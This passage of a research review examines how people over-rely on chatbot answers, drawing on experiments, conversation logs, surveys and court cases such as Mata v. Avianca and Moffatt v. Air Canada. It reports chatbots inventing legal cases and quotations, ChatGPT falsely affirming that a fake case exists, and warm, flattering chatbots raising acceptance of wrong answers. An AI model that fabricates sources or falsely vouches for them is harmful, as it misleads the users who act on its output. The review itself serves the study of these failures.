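Financial incentives restored very little of participants' willingness to say "I don't know", but had more effect on which answers they gave. In Study 2, incentives reduced the number of times participants asked for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised their share of correct answers from 10% to 17%. They would have done much better by declining to answer more often. At those rates, the average participant with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for a participant without it.

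Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" responses, but none of the three experiments confirmed this. Money raised those responses by a few points, if at all, whether or not AI was available.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' behaviour can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That is true if one judges reliance by its outcome, but less clear if one judges the strategy. The AI was unnamed, and participants could not know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. Someone who had seen chatbots answer film questions well had some reason to expect a good answer. When the researchers put the same six questions to the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were frequently right on five. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't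 know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Chatbots usually add reasons to their answers, and sometimes links, and either could help a reader notice an error. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both on 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions after seeing a response to each from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources.

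| What came with Theta's answer | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with bare answers that were wrong than with bare answers that were right, because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On those questions, the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. This selection doesn't distort the comparisons between rows. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

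When Theta was right half the time, links alone led to the most correct final answers, at 52.6%, compared with 51.5% for links and explanations together. If the same rates of agreement held for a better model, the combination would produce more correct answers than links alone once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. The results therefore don't establish that chatbots should drop explanations and show only links.

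Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Participants spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened one. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they had links but opened none, though this difference may partly reflect what kind of person opens links. In the threshold formula, opening a link was a quick check with a low *d*. It usually failed to correct the error, even though the links were all real and mostly led to accurate information. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links, which some commercial products generate, could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

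Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference.

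The content of an explanation may matter as well as its presence. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues on hard science problems, when people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to 74.0% and 58.0%. Adding arguments both for and against it raised acceptance of right answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%.

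Other participants saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. They accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures acceptance rose only for right answers. All of these differences are uncertain, because the main text reports no significance tests and each condition had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each. The seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments therefore amounts to about seven judgements.

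Participants also misjudged what the explanations told them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after the answer was given, so the argument could not describe how the first model had reached that answer.

### Warmth and easy access to web search

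Shaw and Nave wanted participants to judge answers without outside help, as did Palod and colleagues, but real users can look things up. *The Decision to Verify* addresses this limitation with an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer on the page and a button below that opened a Google search. The chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, was right on three questions and wrong on three. A browser extension recorded which web pages participants visited.

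People continued to accept wrong answers despite the search button. Whether they checked depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, and less on the particular answer. Some checked every time and others never did, so neither group focused its checking on the answers that needed it most. Participants also rarely used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

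Half the participants got a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Its answers had the same factual content as the neutral chatbot's, but people agreed more with its wrong answers than with the neutral chatbot's. The comparison may understate the effect of warmth, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

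Accuracy tended to be higher among participants who consulted additional AI sources, but not among those who used ordinary web pages. This is weak evidence that asking a second chatbot helps. For the chatbot's wrong answer, the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in search results, so a quick search was likely to turn up the same error. They also did not assign people to different sources, so the more accurate participants may have been better at finding information in general.

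The experiment may also understate reliance. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes. Some of those excluded were probably clicking through for the money, but others may have been relying on the chatbot without checking its answers.

*The Decision to Verify* also describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people answered medical questions. Participants could consult other sources, and doing so reduced their blind agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. Overall, though, participants with AI checked facts less and were less accurate than those without it. An AI can therefore do harm both by supplying a wrong answer and by displacing a search the person would otherwise have made.

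### Confident wording in different languages

Wording such as "it's definitely" or "I think" might help readers judge when to look something up, if the model uses it accurately and readers interpret it as intended. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) examined both conditions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted models to use such wording when answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong about 15% of the time on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For two smaller Llama models from Meta, the averages were 39% and 49%.

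GPT-4o's wording also followed the norms of each language. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of its expressions were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual people hard geography questions and the opening words of a model's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Readers used to seeing "I think" before ordinary statements have less reason to treat it as a warning.

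The participants saw only the opening words of an answer. This isolates the effect of wording, but someone who reads a full answer can also judge its content. A later section covers experiments that add hedges, highlights, warnings or scores.

### How far the results apply to ordinary use

These experiments estimate how likely people are to accept an answer if it is wrong. They can't show how often people act on wrong answers in daily life, because the researchers chose the error rate. The AI was wrong on about half of the questions in most of the experiments, and on nearly all of them in Marcoccia and colleagues' work. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, they will follow 400 wrong answers out of every 1,000 answers from an assistant that is wrong half the time, but only 24 if it is wrong 3% of the time.

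The 80% could change as well. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that people become complacent about reliable machines, so they might catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. But people often ask chatbots about their own work and lives, where they may know enough to notice a mistake and may have far more to lose than the small sums in these experiments. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

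GPT-4o is more than two years old, but the age of the models matters less here because Shaw and Nave told GPT-4o what answer to give, and the other experiments mostly used answers that the researchers had prepared in advance. A newer model with the same instructions would probably defend the wrong answer at least as fluently. Newer models do affect how often people receive a wrong answer in the first place.

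Deferring to a usually accurate system can also be rational, and Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In Study 1, people who consulted the assistant overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so about three-quarters of the overrides were of wrong answers. If people overrode at the same rates when only 3% of answers were wrong, they would override about 6 wrong answers and 71 right ones in every 1,000, so they would do better to accept everything. Even at the rates achieved with money and feedback, they would override about 13 wrong answers and 76 right ones.

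Encouraging people to trust their own judgement more could therefore make them less accurate. This argument compares following the AI only with relying on unaided judgement, so it doesn't justify skipping a check against an independent source. If a chatbot is right about filing deadlines 97% of the time, the dismissed worker does better to accept its answer than to guess. But 97% is below her 99.7% threshold for acting without a check, so she should still open the tribunal's website.

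## Conversation records and surveys on how often people check

Researchers have studied how often people check chatbots' answers in everyday life by analysing records of real conversations, watching people work and asking them about their habits. The figures differ widely, mostly because each method measures something different.

### How users reply to chatbots

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs, each a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections of English conversations. ShareChat holds conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute.

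A language model gave each user message one of four labels. The table illustrates the labels with invented replies to a chatbot that has just told the dismissed worker she has sixty days to file. The last column shows how often a human coder agreed with the model's labels without seeing them.

| Label | What the user does | Invented reply | Coder agreed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "Which documents do I attach?" | 81% |
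| Checking | Asks for evidence or confirmation | "Are you sure?" | 89% |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or proposes another | "The website says twenty-one." | 92% |
| Not qualifying | Doesn't engage with a checkable claim | "Now write me a birthday poem." | 92% |

About three-quarters of the pairs qualified. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these and accepted it in the rest. The 28.7% figure may be too low, because the coder disagreed with 19% of the "accepting" labels. If all of those replies questioned the answer, the share would be about 40%. Only one person coded the sample, so nobody knows how often a second coder would have agreed.

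The 28.7% figure does not measure how often people verify answers, because it counts "Are you sure?" as checking, and asking that tests an answer only against the system that produced it. The figure also leaves out answers that got no reply, which usually include the last one in a conversation. People often stop typing once they have what they need, so the omitted answer may be the one they act on.

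The recorded answers gave users little to check against. Chatbots invoked an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of qualifying pairs, but gave an explicit web address in only 1.33%. In a small sample, the coder confirmed only about two-thirds of the appeals to authority, which would reduce 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low, because users may have seen links that the records don't contain. The ChatGPT and Gemini records, for example, had no separate field for sources.

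Biswas and Lin found that the wording of an answer was a weak predictor of whether the user would question it. The odds that a user would check an answer rather than accept it were only about 10% higher when the answer expressed uncertainty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions of what the user would do next scored 0.55 when based on features of the answer and 0.59 when based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation.

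Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This resembles the result in *The Decision to Verify*, where some participants checked every time and others never did. But a user may also question most answers in a conversation because the chatbot keeps getting things wrong, and the records don't show which answers were right.

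### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

Suppose the worker confirms a deadline on the tribunal's website, then returns to ask about documents. Her message counts as accepting, just as it would if she had checked nothing, or had opened the wrong page and been falsely reassured. Researchers therefore can't tell from conversation records whether a user checked successfully, checked unsuccessfully or didn't check at all.

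In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed some of these hidden checks by watching 16 academic researchers use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own work while thinking aloud. The participants did not know the study was about checking.

Many participants left the chat to look for sources in search engines, Google Scholar or the original papers. Six put off checking until they needed the information for something like a thesis or a paper. Waiting can be sensible, because an error in someone's notes does little harm until they use it. But a half-hour session can't show whether the six ever checked later.

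Participants checked points that seemed wrong in summaries of papers they knew, but they often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read. They were therefore more likely to check when their own knowledge already gave them some protection against errors. Finding that an output was correct could also make them less careful. One participant confirmed that a quotation was genuine and then didn't check the next two.

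Even careful checks sometimes failed. Some participants searched a paper for a phrase from the chatbot's answer and couldn't find it, because the chatbot had reworded the original. One participant asked three times for sources and received fabricated references. Another opened a paper that a research tool had wrongly labelled a systematic review, believed the label and discarded the paper. The sixteen volunteers were too few to estimate how often checks fail, but they were trained researchers working on tasks that mattered to them.

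### Signs of heavy reliance

Recordings of clicks and keystrokes can reveal behaviour that the text of a chat leaves out. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* reports a study in which 77 people worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave them planted errors and defended those errors when questioned. With 15 minutes for each task, they ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers measured how much the errors affected each person's final work, then looked for patterns of behaviour associated with high or low overreliance.

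When planning the trip, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs without editing them. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. Some participants first read the task text carefully, but this pattern never appeared in the groups of recordings with high overreliance, which suggests that people who relied heavily on the chatbot's answers skipped or skimmed the text. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot's list for one item after another, whereas those with low overreliance read the list and then ranked the items themselves.

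The link with copying is partly built into the measure, because an error in pasted text stays in the person's work unless they remove it. Participants were also told to use the chatbot and had little time, so some may have copied more than they normally would. These behaviours are plausible warning signs, but the researchers did not have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance from them.

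Some people noticed a problem but still relied on the chatbot. In the ranking task, nine participants with high overreliance paused and typed follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported telling the chatbot why they disagreed and being convinced by its reply. Biswas and Lin would probably have counted many of these messages as checks or challenges. In their records, users accepted the chatbot's response in 43.8% of the messages that came right after a check. Some of those users may have received good evidence, while others may have given up a justified doubt.

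### Where the 66% figure comes from

A widely repeated figure is that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying it. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, the professional services firm, which helped fund it. The researchers surveyed 48,340 adults online, including 32,352 employees, in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

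The report's summary describes the 66% as employees who report relying on AI output "without evaluating the information it provides". Students answered a matching question about how often they had "relied on AI output in your studies without evaluating the information". Of those who used AI, 24% answered "never", 27% "rarely", and 49% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". The report counts everyone except the "never" group to reach 76%, and compares this directly with the employees' 66%, so the employee figure presumably also includes people who answered "rarely".

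If so, the 66% is the share of employees who have done this at least once, not the share who do it routinely or the share of outputs left unchecked. It could include someone who carefully checked 99 outputs and skipped the hundredth.

The figure could also understate how many people skip verification. A person can evaluate an answer by reading it critically and deciding that it sounds right, without checking it against anything else. So some of the employees who said they had never relied on output without evaluating it may never have verified any.

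The student results also show that the same person may check AI output at some times and not at others. Gillespie and colleagues report that 52% of students who used AI regularly engaged with it critically, for example by evaluating its output or verifying its accuracy. Since 76% had at some point relied on output without evaluating it, at least 28% must have done both.

More than half of the employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This is more direct evidence of harm than the 66%, but people can report only the mistakes they discovered. The survey also doesn't show how serious the mistakes were, or whether they would have made fewer without AI.

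### Does checking depend on distrust?

If people check chatbots' answers too little because they trust chatbots too much, an obvious remedy is to lower their trust, for example by warning them about hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). Such a warning works only if it lowers trust and lower trust leads people to check more.

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, using many open-ended questions. Most lived in Germany or Switzerland. Among those who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small decrease and 31% a large one.

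Some participants lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example of a hallucination. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. Another reported questioning things much more than before. Lower trust may therefore lead people either to check outputs more or to stop using the model. The survey didn't measure which response was more common. Some of its participants came through the researchers' university and LinkedIn, so its percentages may not apply to users in general.

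In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) tested the link between trust and checking more directly by surveying 153 people from technology-oriented online communities, of whom 67.3% used chatbots daily and 69.9% were students. They rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. 36.6% agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", and 67.3% agreed with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

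The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where −1 would mean that people who trust more always check less, and 0 means no linear relationship. Pyae concludes that people can check routinely while still trusting the chatbot, much as a skilled writer proofreads without expecting the text to be bad. Participants' comments support this. One said that they usually trusted the chatbot if they had given it all the necessary data, but always checked its response.

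The correlation between trust and checking fell from 0.01 to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, when Pyae removed five people who had given the same rating to all ten items. These answers still rule out a strong tendency for trusting people to check less, but not a modest one. Each rating also came from a single question, and such imprecise measures tend to make real relationships harder to detect.

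A correlation across people also can't show how much one person's checking would change if their trust changed. Suppose trust makes people check less, but people who check a lot find the chatbot is usually right and come to trust it more. The two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between trust and checking across the sample, even though a warning that lowered trust would increase checking.

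Two studies that recorded behaviour, *The Decision to Verify* and Shaw and Nave's experiments, found links between people's trust and how they handled a chatbot's answers. But the 16 researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed left many answers unchecked, even though nine of them said they didn't trust language models.

Lowering trust is therefore an unreliable way to increase checking, and it may also lead people to reject good answers. Making checks easier, making them a habit, or adding a gate wouldn't require anyone to trust the chatbot less. When Pyae asked participants what would make them confident enough not to double-check, they most often asked for sources.

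### What people report and what they do

People report checking some kinds of output more than others, and their recorded behaviour follows the same pattern. In Pyae's survey, 68.0% said they always verify factual content, compared with 36.6% for creative ideas. In Biswas and Lin's records, 14.0% of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help were heavily questioned, as were 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. People also say that stakes matter. One participant told Ryser and colleagues that they trusted an answer fully if an error was acceptable, but only 70–80% if the answer had to be correct.

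Figures for how often people check vary more. Two-thirds of Pyae's participants said they double-check before acting, while users in the conversation records questioned fewer than a third of the answers. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of replies, which also excludes checks made outside the chat. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which most participants never opened a link, is a fairer comparison. But those participants were answering set questions in a study, so they had less reason to check than someone about to act on an answer.

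The wording of a survey question can also affect how much checking people appear to do. The same person can truthfully say both that she usually double-checks and that she has sometimes relied on an answer without evaluating it. She may also overstate her checking, since double-checking sounds responsible. Ryser and colleagues cite another survey, EY's AI Sentiment Index 2025, in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify AI-generated content.

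Comparing what the same people say and do would give a clearer answer. The study of 77 people came close, because participants described their strategies after each task. One participant with high overreliance asked the chatbot to summarise the science article and reported that, "after a rough review", the summary was basically consistent with it. The chatbot had been instructed to include errors in that summary. This participant could honestly say in a survey that they check a chatbot's answers before using them.

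## Case reports of decisions made on unchecked output

Court rulings and official inquiries record what happened after someone relied on a wrong output, often in more detail than a survey can. They can't show how often relying on unchecked output goes wrong, because answers that turn out to be right don't lead to inquiries. Nobody in the following cases is known to have seen a trust score, so whether one would have prevented the error is a matter of judgement. The records give some basis for that judgement, since they show what some of the people believed and which warnings they ignored.

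### A lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the suit was on time and then to supply case law. It generated court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and assumed it was "like a super search engine", according to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases.

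Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can read a decision by entering its citation. He searched for one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he submitted it anyway. He testified that he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to access. Looking up the nine decisions that the court later asked to see would have taken less than twenty minutes, at a minute or two each.

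A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the style and grammar but read none of the cited decisions. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and believed his work would be reliable.

Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. When the court demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. In the *Varghese* excerpt, a claim over one man's death turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, so a careful reading alone would have raised doubts.

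Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that two major legal databases contained it. In his first affidavit, Schwartz suggested that the reply had reassured him before a filing. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. The record doesn't support the common account that Schwartz filed the brief because of ChatGPT's reply.

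Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 and required the lawyers to write to the judges named in the fake opinions as their authors. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early, so the penalty is a poor measure of the loss from unchecked output alone. Avianca's lawyers and the court also lost time looking for cases that did not exist.

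A published score might have helped Schwartz if it had measured how often ChatGPT's legal citations were real, because he did not know that it could invent cases. A score for general knowledge would not have shown him that risk. An answer-level score based on the model's own stated confidence might have been high, given how firmly its later answers stated that *Varghese*, an invented case, was real. Even a low score might not have stopped him, since he had already explained away a failed search, which was stronger evidence than a score.

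### Real cases with invented quotations

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) concerned a leasing agent's dispute over pay. Her lawyer's opening brief contained 21 fabricated quotations from court decisions, out of 23 in total. Most of the decisions existed but did not contain the quoted words. The lawyer had not read the decisions and said he did not know that AI could fabricate legal authority.

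He had tried to check the brief, however. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he used ChatGPT to enhance the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. The fabrications still reached the court. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, concludes that "AI cannot verify AI". That is too broad, since a model with access to court records could compare a quotation with the original.

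The lawyer needed to open each decision and search for the quoted words, which was also more demanding than the check Schwartz neglected. Looking up the citations would have missed most of the fabrications, because most of the cases existed. At five minutes per quotation, checking all 23 would have taken just under two hours. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this kind of check.

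The court fined the lawyer $10,000 for the time it had spent on the appeal. His client lost, but the fake quotations probably did not change the result, because the court found her arguments meritless. The court refused to award money to the opposing lawyers, who had not reported the quotations and apparently learned they were fake only from the court.

The lawyer's use of three other models was already a rough check, and all 21 fabrications passed it. They might also have passed a score based on agreement between models. With a threshold of 0.9, a published score for legal tools would instead have required lawyers to check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering, which would put their scores below the threshold.

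California Court of Appeal judges wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Letting lawyers skip this check when a trust score is above some threshold would therefore relax a duty they already have. A score could still serve as a reminder to check, or help lawyers decide which citations to check first.

### How many court decisions involve fabricated material

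Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving material made up by AI by 23 November 2026. Charlotin finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage of the United States is especially strong because court information is easier to get there.

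The figure counts decisions by courts and tribunals, not filings or individual citations. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, which may be a fake case, a false quotation or an invented argument. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He leaves out accusations that appear only in the parties' filings, and fabrications that no court noticed can't appear.

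The quarterly number of decisions fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits mostly better models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The 2026 figures, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of his total for earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of only 712 in late December. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older decisions, which is more than the drop of 86 between the first and third quarters.

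Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so the count can't give an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The barrister Lee (2026) lists 100 British entries, some only suspected, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, but Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes errors more often.

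### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000). Paoli (2025) reports that Deloitte's review contained alleged AI-generated errors, including references to nonexistent academic papers and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

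Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In emails released by DEWR, a journalist asked the department about works the report attributed to legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a book supposedly published in 2021. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have searched a library catalogue for the book in a minute or two.

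Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) replaced the July report with a corrected version in autumn 2025. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. DEWR posted a further corrected version in February 2026, so the first had missed some errors. The errors wasted public officials' time and gave readers reason to doubt the report, but there is no evidence that they led to a wrong decision about a jobseeker.

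An answer-level score could have alerted the person at Deloitte who generated a doubtful reference, but not the department, which received a finished report with ordinary footnotes. A catalogue search is a better check on references than a score because it directly tests whether the work exists, although it can't establish whether the work supports the claim.

### A football match that never took place

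In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The force's report to the local safety advisory group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. In a letter quoted by PC Gamer, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the error came from Microsoft Copilot.

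He had previously told the committee, "We do not use AI." According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he had said that an officer searched football intelligence systems, found nothing, and then "basically Googled" to find previous matches. He later withdrew the claim about Google. If the rest of that account is right, the force, like Schwartz, had searched and found nothing but used the invented result anyway, when a list of either club's past fixtures would have settled the matter in minutes.

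The consequences were serious, but the invented match was only part of the cause. The National (2026) reports that the police watchdog found eight inaccuracies in the force's report, including an overstated number of Dutch police officers at an earlier match in Amsterdam. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* describes another problem, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford and quoted the chief inspector's criticism that senior officers had paid too little attention to important details.

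A score might have caught this error more easily than the others, because the claim was short and factual. But Yona and colleagues reported that such scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, so the error could quite possibly have passed. Removing the match would still have left seven inaccuracies and the bias, and the force might well have made the same recommendation. General warnings had not prevented the error either. The JC reports that an ethics panel had asked the force about the proper use of AI a month before the decision to ban the fans.

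### Climbing Mount Shasta with a chatbot's plan

In August 2026, three novice hikers got lost while descending Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot peak in California. They told the sheriff's office they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for information about the route and what to pack (El-Bawab, 2026, *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued*). The office called this a "critical misstep".

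A group of hikers who used AI to plan a trip up Mount Shasta left their camp at about 8,400 feet at around 3 a.m. on a Sunday, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that they reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the turnaround time rangers recommend. One of them fell and injured a knee on the way down, and the group spent the night in a canyon before rescuers found them.

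It is hard to tell how much of this Gemini caused. The sheriff's office relayed the hikers' account of its role, and the hikers may have misremembered its advice or ignored parts of it. They also used YouTube and a phone app, according to Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*. Hikers can make similar mistakes without a chatbot. KOBI 5 describes a separate search on the mountain for three hikers who were running out of daylight and had googled a faster way down.

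The hikers could have checked the plan with a short call to the rangers before the trip. But the noon rule was an even better safeguard, because it worked whether or not the plan was right. By noon the hikers had been climbing for nine hours, and the rule would have required them to turn around. A trust score attached to the plan days earlier could not have reflected how slowly they were climbing, and a high score might even have encouraged them to continue.

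### When a company's own chatbot misinforms a customer

In most of these cases, professionals put a chatbot's output into their own work, and the law or their employer held them responsible for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who should pay when a company's own chatbot misinforms a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, but a page linked in the answer stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

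Moffatt could have discovered with one click that another part of Air Canada's website contradicted the chatbot, and the airline argued that its website had the correct information. The tribunal still held Air Canada responsible and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning applies either way.

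The ruling makes Air Canada bear the loss. The airline was best placed to prevent it, because it could correct one chatbot, while customers would each have to check the chatbot's answers. The ruling also avoids the problem of the clerk and the client, in which the person who decides whether to check does not bear the loss. A low trust score beside the answer might have prompted Moffatt to open the link, but it could also have let the airline argue that he had been warned, which a later section discusses.

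### Why reviewers missed the errors

The people in these cases usually had a practical way to check the output. Most checks would have taken minutes, and the longest, in the California appeal, about two hours. Schwartz, and possibly the police, also explained away a warning. The time and effort of checking therefore explain only part of the problem. A person also has to believe that the particular error is possible. Schwartz assumed the case he was looking for was just hard to find, because it had not occurred to him that it might be invented.

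A second person did not reliably catch the errors. LoDuca reviewed the brief for style, and the opposing lawyers in California answered the arguments without noticing the fake quotations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court order that contained a nonexistent decision, invented passages of legislation and statements attributed to fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone onto the docket. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction and assigned the case to another judge.

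People who review or sign a colleague's document usually don't see the chatbot conversation behind it. A score displayed in the chat is lost when someone copies the answer into a brief or a report, so the person who signs never sees it. A check on documents would need to keep the score attached to each claim, or require the author to record what they had checked and against which source. The California court's simpler rule would have required LoDuca to read the cited decisions himself before signing, and he would have found that they did not exist.

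## Tests of software that acts on model output

Software may pass one model's answer to another without anyone reading it. Suppose the dismissed worker's union uses an orchestrator to prepare tribunal claims. The orchestrator splits the job among subagents. One finds the time limit, another works out the last filing date, and a third drafts the claim. The orchestrator copies each subagent's text reply into its next instruction. If the first subagent wrongly replies "sixty days", the second correctly adds sixty days to the date of dismissal, and the wrong deadline goes into the union's calendar.

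When software acts on model output unchecked, it is because the design doesn't include a check, not because someone chose to skip it. The orchestrator often receives a reply without the evidence behind it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a four-agent pipeline to study company accounts. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, with no source documents or confidence scores. The last agent reviewed the report but could check only whether it was internally consistent, so a report that used the same wrong figure throughout would pass.

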